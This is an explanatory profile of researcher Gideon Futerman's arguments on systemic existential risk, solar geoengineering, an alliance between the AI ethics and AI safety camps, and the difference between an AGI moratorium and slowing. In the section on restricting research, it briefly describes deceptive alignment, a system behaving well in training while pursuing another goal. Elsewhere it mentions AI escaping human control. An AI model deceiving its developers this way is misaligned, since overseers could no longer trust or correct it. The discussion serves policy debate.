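# Gideon Futerman on AI Risk Politics, Coalitions with AI Ethics, and Pausing AI

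## Who is Gideon Futerman, and how does he think about existential risk?

Gideon Futerman is a researcher on global catastrophic risk, the chance of disasters that would badly damage human life worldwide. His background is in climate, and he has worked on both artificial intelligence and solar geoengineering (proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space). From 2022 he argued about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people there treated the danger from AI as a technical problem. Futerman argued that the problem was political and that AI companies were creating the danger. His advice, which was unusual for that audience, was to oppose those companies together with critics of AI whose worries were quite different from their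 own.

Futerman's public record is short. He joined the forum in December 2021, according to his profile there, and held a research fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative in the summer of 2022. He then went to the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) during a year off from an Earth sciences degree at Oxford. According to CSER, he studied how solar geoengineering could raise or lower existential risk. In March 2023 he hosted a workshop on that subject with CSER researcher SJ Beard. He later published more on AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a national race to superintelligence and lists his affiliation as the University of Oxford. AI Frontiers, an online publication, ran an article by Katzke and Futerman in April 2025 and describes him as an independent researcher and an Oxford student.

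His writing on AI keeps returning to a dispute between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. People in the safety camp mainly fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a global catastrophe, while those in the ethics camp mainly care about harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. Ethics people often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is hurting now, and that it flatters AI companies by making their products sound all-powerful. Safety people tend to answer that a catastrophe would be far worse than any present harm, and that rules against biased software would do little to prevent one.

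### One hazard at a time, or one fragile system

In November 2022, at an effective altruism (EA) conference in Rotterdam, Futerman made an argument about method that helps explain much of his writing about AI. In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of his talk, Futerman (2022) said that EA had settled into one way of studying existential risk and was neglecting another. He called the script a conversation starter and said it mostly combined other people's ideas. Many writers in EA reserve "existential" for extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but Futerman, following Beard and colleagues, also includes the collapse of civilisation and the major catastrophes that people usually associate with it.

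The simple paradigm, as Futerman calls it, works roughly as follows. A researcher lists the hazards: artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches humans across most mental tasks), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. For each hazard, the researcher looks for a "kill mechanism", a chain of causes that leads from the hazard to the end of humanity, and estimates its probability with forecasts, thought experiments and small formal models. The researcher then ranks the hazards, giving priority to those that are large, that few people work on, and that somebody could do something about. The method requires the hazards to be more or less independent, because otherwise it makes no sense to ask which is the biggest.

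Futerman cited *The Precipice*, the 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, as evidence that EA thinks this way, because it gives each hazard its own probability. He added that his own fellowship had sorted its fellows by hazard, and that the conference's app had two interest categories for AI and none for systemic risk. The book is better evidence than the app, which proves very little because any organiser needs categories.

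His alternative begins with four terms that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses to break risk down: hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response. He explains the first three with a peanut allergy. The peanut is the hazard, the allergy is the vulnerability, and being in the same room as the peanut is the exposure. He leaves response out of the example, but it would be whether anybody nearby has an adrenaline injector and uses it. Someone who studies only the hazard will miss at least three other ways to protect the patient: reducing the vulnerability, limiting the exposure and improving the response. Applied to civilisation, this means asking which systems would fail under strain and how to make them tougher, even when nobody knows what the strain will be.

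Futerman thinks this matters more than it used to because food, finance, trade and climate now depend so heavily on one another. He argued that in a world so tightly connected, nobody can write out the route to disaster in advance, and he distinguished this from the claim that "there is complexity therefore risk". A failure in one system may set off a failure in the next (a cascade), or a system may pass a threshold beyond which it changes quickly and does not change back. The 2008 financial crisis spread in this way, and the effects of a modest volcanic eruption might too. Lara Mani, whose research he cites, has looked for "pinch points" where a small eruption could interrupt enough trade and communication to cause a global disaster. Small hazards are usually more common than large ones, so if they can start cascades, a list of only giant hazards leaves out many possible causes of disaster.

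Futerman would therefore talk about "risk" and the things that contribute to it, rather than "risks", which suggests separate problems to solve one by one. He also prefers foresight to forecasting. Forecasters try to say what will happen and how probable it is, whereas people doing foresight collect samples of what could happen, without probabilities, and look for weaknesses that recur. Futerman admitted that he could not prove the picture of the world behind this approach, and called it a shift in worldview more than a change in the facts. Readers with a different worldview could therefore reject the approach.

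### Climate change and the direct/indirect distinction

Ord already separates direct existential risks from indirect ones, which make a direct risk more likely, and this distinction could be used to defend the simple approach. Futerman replied that the line is hard to draw. He asked whether a rock would be the direct risk if a nuclear war killed everyone except one person, who then tripped on it and fell off a cliff. He conceded that this example was absurd and offered a more serious one, in which a deadly pandemic spreads only because of international trade and governments respond by cutting transport. Climate change has already hurt harvests, and the poor harvests and transport cuts together cause famine and collapse, which neither would have caused alone.

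The pandemic example shows why the shares of risk assigned to different causes can add up to more than 100%. When two causes are both necessary, removing either one prevents the disaster, so each can be credited with all of it. A table that gives each hazard its own slice of total risk cannot show this. We can still ask a weaker question, which is how far overall risk would fall if one cause were removed. Futerman used that version himself when a critic asked him for a number.

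Climate change was his main example of what the simple approach misses. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from it at 0.1%. William MacAskill, another philosopher in the movement, had written that it was hard to see how even seven to ten degrees of warming could cause collapse. John Halstead, a researcher, had concluded in a very long report that climate change was neither a direct risk nor much of a contributor to direct risks. Futerman objected that all three were testing single chains of cause, such as whether heat would make the planet uninhabitable or whether farming everywhere would fail. He preferred the approach of *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, which describes food failures, economic damage and water shortages occurring together and worsening one another.

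Ord had argued that one catastrophe is more likely than two at once. That is a strong argument for independent events, because two events with a 10% chance each will coincide 1% of the time. If the first raises the chance of the second to 50%, they coincide 5% of the time. The combination still cannot be more likely than the first event alone, but it is now too likely to leave out, particularly if neither event would be fatal by itself.

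Ord was among the first to comment on *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, and his reply suggested that much of the apparent conflict between his approach and Futerman's came from different uses of the word "existential". His 0.1% estimate used the strict definition, under which humanity loses almost all its long-term potential. He put the chance of climate change causing a deep collapse of civilisation at about 1%, with eventual recovery in most cases, and thought climate change mattered more as a risk factor than as a direct risk. (Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thought even the 1% too high.) In another comment, Futerman reluctantly estimated that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to overall existential risk, a range that includes Ord's 1%.

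The disagreement with Halstead went deeper and ran from November 2022 into January 2023. Halstead pointed out that economic models of climate damage, even when they add up losses from farming, sea level and heat, project a world about 1–5% poorer than it would have been without warming, and still richer than today. Futerman answered that such models work near present conditions but fail at the extremes that matter here. He cited past societies that collapsed partly because of a changing climate. Halstead replied that those collapses were local, that cooling had caused most of them, and that they had struck societies where nearly everyone farmed. He added that deaths from weather disasters have fallen enormously over the past century, which he thought was hard to reconcile with a world growing more fragile.

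Futerman said he did not think climate change was likely to cause a catastrophe, but he objected that Halstead had not shown the probability to be tiny. He argued that for existential risks, "this won't happen" should carry a heavier burden of proof than "this could plausibly happen", because the evidence is thin and the systems are poorly understood. He also asked why Halstead would accept speculative forecasts about AI and engineered diseases but not about the climate. Halstead answered that half an hour's reading about gene synthesis was enough to show him a major danger, while six years of climate research had not. He asked Futerman to set out one cascade that would end in catastrophe, and the exchange stopped there.

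The request was reasonable, because Halstead had traced causal chains from climate change through civil conflict and political instability to war between states, and Futerman had called them too simple. Anyone who makes that criticism should give readers at least one worked example of a less simple chain, with some account of how strong each link is. Futerman has a better case on the burden of proof, since a model fitted to ordinary years is poor evidence about a one-in-a-hundred disaster.

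### Solar geoengineering as a trial of the method

Futerman's own research, on solar radiation modification (SRM), gave him a problem that precaution could not settle. Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation, and greenhouse gases trap part of it. SRM would reduce the amount of sunlight coming in. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Another is to brighten clouds so that they reflect more light. Thinning certain other clouds is a related idea, but not quite SRM. SRM would probably lower temperatures, but it would leave the greenhouse gases in place. If people stopped it suddenly, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

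Avoiding unfamiliar territory is not an option with SRM, because a hotter climate is unfamiliar too. Futerman compared the situation to already being in a dark forest, hearing howling, and having no safe direction to walk in. The worst case for SRM is a double catastrophe, in which a war or some other disaster stops the spraying and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. Futerman had looked at one such case, a nuclear war that throws soot into the stratosphere and cools the planet. He found no clear sign that SRM would make the effects of such a war worse, and thought it would probably soften them slightly. He rightly concluded that hazards that interact are not always more dangerous together.

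The March 2023 workshop is an example of foresight in practice. Between November 2022 and January 2023, experts used a technique called ParEvo to write branching stories about SRM from 2030 to 2050, which workshop participants then critiqued. Futerman and Beard write in *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification* that every plausible route to global catastrophe involving SRM passed through at least one of three things: severe climate damage, termination shock, or conflict between states. In one story, a great power tolerates SRM until a weather disaster strikes and its public blames the spraying. The government then threatens war unless SRM stops, and other states decide that termination is the lesser danger. The physics of aerosols would not predict that sequence, and participants concluded that politics would matter as much as physical systems in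 deciding whether SRM raises or lowers the risk. Among their own proposals, Futerman and Beard asked national security establishments not to turn SRM into a security issue and militaries to stay out of the research, a concern Futerman raises again in his later writing about AI.

Martijn Klop, a commenter on the 2022 talk, had warned that praise of complexity can become an applause light, a phrase that everyone cheers because nobody could disagree with it. He wanted Futerman to show that a model from complexity science explained something simpler models could not. The workshop does not meet that standard. Futerman and Beard give no probabilities, decline to say whether SRM would raise or lower the risk overall, and report that the groups hardly discussed how termination shock would lead to a global catastrophe. A better answer to Klop came from another commenter, Haydn Belfield, who pointed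 to work by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on how islands would cope with disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and it has closed its only oil refinery. Someone working down a list of hazards might never have noticed this dependence on imported fuel, which a government can act on.

### Setting priorities without estimates

EA exists to decide which causes deserve limited resources, so the hardest objection is that a funder who has given up ranking hazards needs another way to choose. Futerman raised this himself at the end of the talk and said he had no answer.

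He argued for variety, borrowing the case from the philosopher Adrian Currie, who compares research to a landscape in which the peaks are important findings. Researchers can climb the peaks they already know or look for new ones. Currie thinks they should search more for new peaks in a field where nobody can run the decisive experiment twice and people are unsure even which questions to ask. Futerman concluded that funders should pay for some work they expect to lead nowhere, and should give up some of their power over the field. He did not want to abolish the simple approach, which he likened to Newtonian physics because it is incomplete but much easier to make progress with.

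Ord agreed that the field needs both simple and complex approaches but thought that added complexity has to be justified. In his comment on the talk, he wrote that he starts with a simple model and adds complexity only to repair an obvious fault. He argued that other people can quickly check the results of a simple model, while the insight from a complex one is often available only to the person who built it. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thought that Futerman was addressing people who already agreed with him, because those who work on these problems full time know that hazards interact.

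Halstead objected most forcefully, arguing that if climate change can add as much as a percentage point of existential risk through cascades, so can badly priced water, housing regulation, the drug war and many other problems with a similar economic cost. Together, these risks would mean that "doom is almost certain". He also asked why the world had not collapsed after some weather disaster in 1980, when it was poorer and less able to cope. Even if cascades are real, he could not see why they would change the ranking of the top causes, since AI and engineered weapons could set off cascades too.

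The first two of these points are weaker than they look. Halstead named eleven problems, which at one percentage point each add up to a risk of about 11%. That is alarming but far from certain doom. On the point about 1980, Futerman answered that a 5% chance of a cascade over a century gives little reason to expect one already. At that rate, the chance of forty years without one is about 98%. He did not really answer the question about ranking. He said that he also worried about AI and biological risks and that the talk had never been only about climate, which may be true but does not help anyone choose between them. His own estimate of total existential risk ran from 0.01% to 10%, a thousandfold range that is too wide for allocating a budget, and he said that he had little confidence in such figures.

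### Where AI fits

Futerman said little about AI in the talk, but he noticed an inconsistency that was awkward for his audience. People in EA who accepted the usual worry about AGI without knowing exactly how it would kill them asked for a worked-out kill mechanism when somebody raised climate change. The worry about AGI is that at some level of ability, AI systems start improving AI systems, each improvement speeds up the next, and people end up sharing the world with something much smarter than they are. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* recommends this kind of reasoning, in which crossing a threshold starts a feedback loop with consequences that nobody can predict.

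A sceptic can respond to the comparison by demanding a mechanism in both cases. A commenter called titotal did so under the talk, complaining that AI researchers describe at length how a system might gain power but say little about how it would then kill people. titotal argued that any real attack would go wrong somewhere, and that a peaceful world with good defences against pandemics and nuclear war might survive an attack that a divided and hungry one would not. Manheim disagreed, arguing that preparing for particular disasters would not help much against a highly superhuman system that controlled everybody's communications. How much Futerman's approach adds on AI therefore depends partly on how powerful the first dangerous systems are, since the state of the world matters more if they are weaker.

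He also wanted people to ask what drives risk in general, because nobody knows which hazard will prove fatal. He mentioned Kemp's work on "agents of doom", the key actors behind the hazards. He also raised the idea that if new technology keeps creating danger, people could make every effort to stop developing it, since "these things are not inevitable". He did not fully endorse this, and granted that MacAskill had made a fairly good case that technological stagnation has its own dangers. For AI, asking what drives risk means studying the companies, the governments and the competition between them as closely as the technology. Futerman's later proposals do this, and they take the opposition to geoengineering as one of their models.

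Other writers have since described AI catastrophes that fit his complex paradigm better than an intelligence explosion does, though nothing suggests that they took the idea from him. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system overpowers humanity, with an accumulative one, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecure systems and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, these institutions depend less on people, who could lose control of them without any machine rebelling. Kasirzadeh's account is especially relevant to the quarrel between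 the ethics and safety camps, because it treats the harms that the ethics camp studies as steps towards the catastrophe that the safety camp fears.

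## Why does he want AI ethics and AI safety advocates to act together?

Futerman argued for an alliance in *We are fighting a shared battle*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two days earlier, and he thought public attention to AI might never again be so favourable to slowing it down. He also worried about a growing group of enthusiasts who wanted to speed AI up and remove its safety filters, some of whom had begun to treat ethics and safety advocates as a single enemy. He argued that if the two camps kept mocking each other, the enthusiasts could outmanoeuvre them both.

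### The argument in steps

The essay is a call to action, but its reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI harms people because people choose to build it, give it power and put it to use.
2. A few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, make the most important of these choices, and hardly anyone can hold them to account.
3. This is so whether today's AI is a "stochastic parrot" or is close to superintelligence.
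4. Therefore people who disagree about the science can share a political aim, which is to curb the companies' power and slow or stop their work on AGI.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They meant that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training text, without understanding them. Many people in the ethics camp see AI this way.

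Futerman supports the claim about human choice by arguing that the harm would stop if the companies stopped developing AI and everyone stopped deploying it. That is true of almost any technology, so the harder question is whether anyone could make the companies stop. He answers that societies have curbed corporate power before, and mentions colonial trading companies, the American trusts of the Progressive Era and German industry after the war. At least some of the ethics camp has common ground with him here. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, similarly complained in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that many leading proponents of AI treat superintelligence as inevitable.

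His evidence against the companies is mostly about how they treat critics on their own staff. Half of OpenAI's safety team had left to start another company, Google had sacked prominent members of its ethics team, and Microsoft had sacked an entire ethics team. He calls the companies "agents of doom", a phrase from Luke Kemp that he had already used in his Rotterdam talk. This is a good reason to distrust them, but it doesn't show that they cause most of the harm. Futerman's own examples include bias in healthcare and facial recognition, where hospitals and police forces often buy the software from other firms. He blames those purchases on hype from the few companies pursuing AGI, but hospitals and police were buying such systems years before ChatGPT, so that hype can only be part of the explanation.

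Futerman's case for acting together rests mainly on the claim that it makes no difference how clever AI is. If AI is a parrot, he argues, companies can use the promise of AGI to excuse the damage their products do now, and hype leads people to put stupid systems in charge of important things. Even a stupid system could contribute to a catastrophe if a government connected it to its nuclear weapons. If AI is close to superintelligence, he argues, the research is reckless. Either way, he thinks both camps should want to slow or halt the research, reduce the hype and get the public and governments to examine what the companies are doing.

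### Risk without consent

Futerman also thinks the companies have no right to make these decisions, whatever the outcome. He complains that society has accepted "the right for powerful tech companies to decide our future for us". In his view, a few people collect the profits while everyone bears the risk, and the harm falls hardest on those with the least power. He adds that many researchers at these companies carry on with their work even though they believe it could well end very badly.

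This argument doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, which makes it a better basis for an alliance than any claim about superintelligence. It needs some tightening, because cars and power stations also put people at risk without each person's consent. In democracies, legislatures, regulators and courts can refuse such risks on the public's behalf. Futerman's complaint is strongest where no such body exists, and in March 2023 almost nobody had the authority to stop a company from training a larger model. So if a legislature weighed the risks properly and allowed AGI, the objection about consent would mostly disappear, even if AGI were just as dangerous.

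### Why he would restrict research

Futerman rejects the common view that regulation should cover only what companies release and leave research alone. He rejects it for both of the worlds he describes. If AI is a parrot, research brings the companies money, prestige and influence over public debate, all of which make a harmful release harder to prevent. He says people worry about the same slippery slope in solar geoengineering. If AI is close to superintelligence, he thinks it is already too dangerous for anyone to possess, because rules about its use can break down. He also mentions deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. A ban on release gives little protection in that case, because the developers themselves have misjudged the system.

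He opposes the push towards larger and more general models with almost no oversight, but does not want to stop all AI research. The argument about superintelligence supports this focus well. The argument about parrots is less convincing, since a company can also gain money and influence from a narrow product.

### What each camp would bring, and what they would do

Futerman cites earlier papers that tried to bring the camps together, by Prunkl and Whittlestone, Baum, Stix and Maas, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh. He says that all of them except Baum proposed narrower cooperation than he does, and that they wrote more about research than about politics. He also says that none of them went as far as treating all the main harms of AI as cases of the concentration of power in and through AI.

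He thinks the ethics camp was right about where the danger comes from, even if it underestimated how bad things could get. He also thinks it has done better at deflating hype, whereas safety people may have helped to speed AI up. Safety researchers, in turn, have produced methods that make models behave more ethically, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. They could also offer urgency, practice in thinking about systems that do not exist yet, and a reason to act on research before the harm appears.

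Futerman wants the alliance to reduce the hype around AI, but he also wants to use the alarm that existential risk creates. These aims are in tension because people who think AI is a parrot see warnings about superintelligence as hype. In their view, joining the campaign would mean helping to advertise AI companies' products.

He proposes ordinary political methods: opinion pieces in major newspapers, protests, work through political parties, and publicising what company leaders have said about the risks they are taking. For policy, he suggests compute governance (controlling the specialised chips that AI needs), competition law, liability for harmful outputs, and support for copyright suits. He thinks campaigners have made too little use of the courts, and that human rights cases might also be possible. He wants all this in addition to technical safety research and quieter policy work, which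 he would also expand greatly but considers very far from sufficient. At this stage he does not distinguish slowing AI from a permanent moratorium, though he later would.

### Three replies

David Mathers, a commenter on the forum, disputed the claim that it makes no difference whether AI is a parrot. He argued that if it is, the expected harm is much smaller, and the benefits of commercial AI could easily outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings benefits of 100 and does ordinary harm of 40. Stopping it would then be a mistake, even though the harm is real. If there is also a 5% chance of a catastrophe that does 10,000 of harm, the expected harm rises to 540 and stopping looks sensible.

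Futerman answered that a parrot could still cause a catastrophe through nuclear command systems. He added that by Mathers's reasoning the ethics camp should be keener on AI than the safety camp, but it was more hostile. Mathers replied that the nuclear danger justifies keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, which is a far narrower measure than blocking AI development. He pointed out that wind farms aren't bad overall just because they do some harm to wildlife. On the ethics camp's hostility, he said that people are often insensitive to scale and may denounce a moderate harm as fiercely as an enormous one.

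Futerman then narrowed his claim. He was writing for people who already thought the current path was too risky, and he told anyone who thought AGI distant and present harms minor that "this essay simply isn't addressed to you". This is a fair way to defend a call for a coalition, but it limits his argument a good deal. The argument now needs an extra premise, that the risks are already too high, and whether anyone should accept that premise plainly depends in part on how clever AI is. He also leaves out undecided politicians and voters, whom his campaign would need.

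Even people who accept the extra premise may want different remedies. In *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024), Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas found a lot of agreement between the camps, including distrust of technology companies and support for many of the same policies. They also thought the chance of AI escaping human control was arguably one of the root disagreements, and that it led to further disputes about urgency and which regulations are proportionate. Futerman is probably right that the camps can agree on whom to oppose, but they may disagree about how much to ask for.

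Keller Scholl, another commenter, thought Futerman had the wrong precedents, because no major government had regarded the technologies that campaigners blocked as a core national interest, whereas the United States and China both saw AI as one. Scholl wrote that persuading two rival superpowers to give up a militarily useful technology would be unprecedented, though slowing it down might be possible. Futerman granted that this might be "straightforwardly correct". He mentioned the regulation of biological weapons as a possible counterexample, and said that other plans for governing AI were just as unprecedented, such as trusting one actor to build a transformative technology and never misuse it. He also suggested that large general models might be no more useful to armies than narrow systems, and that governments might see private companies with such models as rivals.

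Later events have weakened the suggestion about armies. The AI publication Transformer reported in *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* that by late February 2026, Anthropic was in a public fight with the Pentagon, and OpenAI had replaced it as the supplier of AI for the US military's classified systems. The fight fits Futerman's idea that states and companies would become rivals. But the military changed supplier and kept using the technology, which is closer to what Scholl expected.

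An anonymous commenter worried that groups in a coalition may dilute their goals, and that their members may stop saying what they think for fear of seeming weird to their allies. The commenter also said that the two camps would want different tests of AI models. Futerman was happy to have both kinds of test, because every extra hurdle would slow the companies down. He described the cooperation he wanted as "Not everyone, not all the time, not on everything", and said that a critic would have to show that even a little more of it would be harmful. This answers the worry about dilution reasonably well, since each group can keep its own projects. It is a weaker answer to the worry about honesty, because people can start to censor themselves over a single joint campaign. Another reader gave a better answer to that worry, saying that allies also know things a group doesn't, so working with them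 could make its thinking better or worse overall.

### Is geoengineering a fair precedent?

Futerman's main reason for optimism came from his own field, solar geoengineering. He wrote that coalitions much smaller and poorer than any AI critics could assemble had halted its development for at least a decade. He added that similar coalitions had constrained genetically modified crops in some regions, nuclear energy, and the peaceful use of nuclear explosives.

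A coalition that could stop an unfunded geoengineering experiment may be far too weak to stop the pursuit of superintelligence, because of the money involved. Nobody can sell a cooler planet to some people and withhold it from others. A research group that drops an experiment loses very little, and few investors will fight to save it. AI companies already have paying users, and a scientist who opposes superintelligence wrote in Asia Times that the goal has hundreds of billions of dollars of investment behind it.

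Modified crops and nuclear power are better tests because they had real commercial value, but opponents got them restricted only in some countries. A European ban on modified crops gives Europeans who dislike them most of what they want, whereas a European ban on AGI would protect nobody from a superintelligence built in California. Nuclear explosives for digging canals and freeing gas did go out of use everywhere, but they never had much of a market. None of Futerman's cases combines great commercial value with a worldwide halt. They do support his more modest claim that public opposition can change the course of a technology. Regional limits could still slow AI if they covered the places where companies build the largest models.

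### Coalitions in 2025 and 2026

The first test of the alliance came within weeks and went badly. Later in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it, but according to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers criticized it for focusing on speculative risks and neglecting harm that AI companies were already causing. That May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic made things worse by signing a one-sentence warning about extinction. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, called the warning "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

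The Future of Life Institute tried again on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The condition about public support is close to Futerman's point about consent. The political range of the signatories also fits his approach, since he had wanted to show people across the political spectrum that the companies threatened their own idea of a better world. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) named Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page later showed 134,015 signatures.

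Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that none of the heads of the leading American AI companies signed this time, though he had invited them all. Their absence weakens the charge that the campaign is marketing for AI companies. The main pushback described in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* came from Dean Ball and Sriram Krishnan, who have both advised the Trump White House on AI, not from the ethics camp.

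It is harder to tell how many ethics researchers joined. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists notable signatories. The closest to an ethics researcher is probably Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advises the Vatican on AI. The list doesn't include Bender or Gebru. But press releases usually list famous people, so the list is weak evidence that the ethics camp as a whole stayed out.

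The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds demands that suit the ethics camp, such as no AI monopolies, legal liability for developers and democratic authority over major changes to work and society. Its endorsers include Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI, and Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy. PauseAI, ControlAI and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all firmly in the safety camp, also endorsed it. This is the kind of alliance Futerman had asked for, although endorsers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so Whittaker may not support every one of them. Trade unions, churches and conservative groups seem to have been easier to recruit than ethics research groups. Several of them endorsed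 the declaration, but as of May 2026 three of the best-known groups on the ethics side, DAIR, AI Now and Data & Society, were not listed as endorsers.

Some prominent ethics researchers remained openly hostile. In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings were part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that drew attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). That month, in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk with Tegmark. Sanders has spent his career attacking corporate power, so on Futerman's theory he should have been an ideal person to unite the camps. But Bender and Hanna did not think a shared opponent excused what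 they saw as hype.

Cooperation has been easier in street protests. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms, led about 300 people past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Transformer reported that the marchers included people who feared extinction, illustrators angry about AI companies using their work, and people worried about data centres. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops, which would be one answer to Futerman's complaint about consent. The march was larger than PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, which drew only a few dozen people, but it was still tiny by London standards.

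Specific demands also seem to attract groups that broad declarations do not. Data & Society did not sign the declaration, but both it and the Future of Life Institute signed a joint letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, urging Congress to act for workers and their communities. Neither organisation had to change its mind about superintelligence to sign the letter.

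## What kind of pause does he support, and how long could it last?

In his 2023 essay, Futerman wanted AI development to slow down or stop, but he didn't say for how long or what would count as success. In *Deconfusing Pauses*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in the second half of 2024, he argued that people who call for a "pause" may want either a moratorium or slowing, which are quite different. He uses "moratorium" to mean a lasting, enforced international ban on developing AGI, and "slowing" to mean any measure that delays AGI.

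Futerman calls a moratorium a theory of victory, meaning an account of how the danger ends. Slowing AI development doesn't settle how the danger ends, but the extra time might let researchers solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or let governments prepare, perhaps by setting up a moratorium. He supports slowing because it would help under many plans. He is less sure about a permanent moratorium, but told a commenter that he was moving closer to supporting one.

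He wanted people to drop the word "pausing" because it misleads them in two ways. Some assume that slowing AI requires a strict global agreement, so they give up on it. Others assume that once slowing has begun, a permanent ban will follow fairly easily.

### Two proposals under one word

Futerman imagines a moratorium beginning with the United States and China, which would have to agree that AGI is too dangerous for anyone to build. Enforcement could be weak at first, but it would eventually have to cover private companies as well as states, perhaps backed by the threat of force. He models the idea on proposals to put nuclear weapons under international control, which nobody ever carried out. He calls it incredibly ambitious, but doubts that it is more ambitious than any other theory of victory for AGI.

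AI development could slow for much more ordinary reasons. Companies might be unable to satisfy safety regulators, liability law might make large models too risky to sell, or training might become so expensive that nobody wants to pay for it.

| | Moratorium | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Needs an international agreement | Can start with one state or company |
| Enforcement | Strict, possibly with threats of force or help from advanced narrow AI | Ordinary regulation and liability may be enough |
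| Sovereignty | A new international body limits what states may do | States act much as they already do on nuclear energy or human cloning |
| Securitisation (treating AI as a threat that justifies extraordinary measures) | States must see AGI as a threat to all humanity | Unnecessary, since governments may act for other reasons, such as cybersecurity |
| Verification | May need new technology | Can use existing technology |
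| Durability | Must survive changes in how people build AI | Targets current methods and might buy years or decades |

The table slightly oversimplifies this division. Futerman thought the United States might be able to impose a moratorium by itself, though he wasn't sure.

Futerman uses "slowing" for measures such as a US legal limit on the computation used to train a model, which Britain, Japan and the European Union then copy. Such a limit needs no treaty, regulators could concentrate on the largest data centres, and a government could justify it by citing cyberattacks without mentioning extinction.

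But it would make a poor moratorium, because a new government could repeal it and countries that hadn't copied it could carry on. The limit would also get weaker every year as researchers found ways to get the same ability from less computation. A contributor to the forum's 2023 debate on pausing AI cited an estimate, from computer vision, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months. At that rate, a system that needed sixteen times the permitted computation at the start would fit within the limit three years later. A moratorium would need an institution that could keep lowering the limit, inspect data centres abroad and write new rules if people began building AI differently.

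### A ban with no end date

One commenter on *Deconfusing Pauses* liked the idea of a moratorium lasting years or decades, but thought a permanent one would be a disaster. As science and technology advance, the commenter argued, AGI gets easier to build, so the authorities would need ever harsher controls and would eventually have to watch every person and computer constantly. The only way to avoid this would be to stop scientific progress in general. The commenter thought either outcome would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential. The commenter also suspected that some technologies are out of reach without superintelligence, so even a world under constant surveillance might eventually stagnate.

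Futerman replied that he saw the moratorium as a case of differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. The ban can last as long as the physical and social tools for upholding it improve faster than progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). He accepted that this would drastically slow one part of science and that his answer combined some stagnation with some surveillance, but he didn't think either had to be extreme. He also doubted that so much technology depends on ASI, and said treating access to all of it as hugely valuable makes progress an end in itself. If a ban was feasible, he thought "timescales well beyond decades would be very desirable".

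The reply states the conditions for a lasting ban but gives little reason to think they hold. Suppose that training an AGI would cost $10 billion today. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, and the nine-month estimate also holds, the cost would fall to about $60,000 in ten years. A ban would presumably slow this down by restricting research on chips and algorithms. But even at a tenth of the speed, the cost would fall to about $25 million after fifty years, which many companies could afford. Inspectors would then have to watch more than a few enormous data centres, and they might be able to keep enforcing the ban only through the surveillance that the commenter feared.

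Futerman hoped narrow AI would help with monitoring and enforcement. Perhaps it could detect forbidden training runs without exposing everything else people do on their computers, but he doesn't explain how. He also doesn't say how governments would stop people from learning how to build general systems through research on powerful narrow ones.

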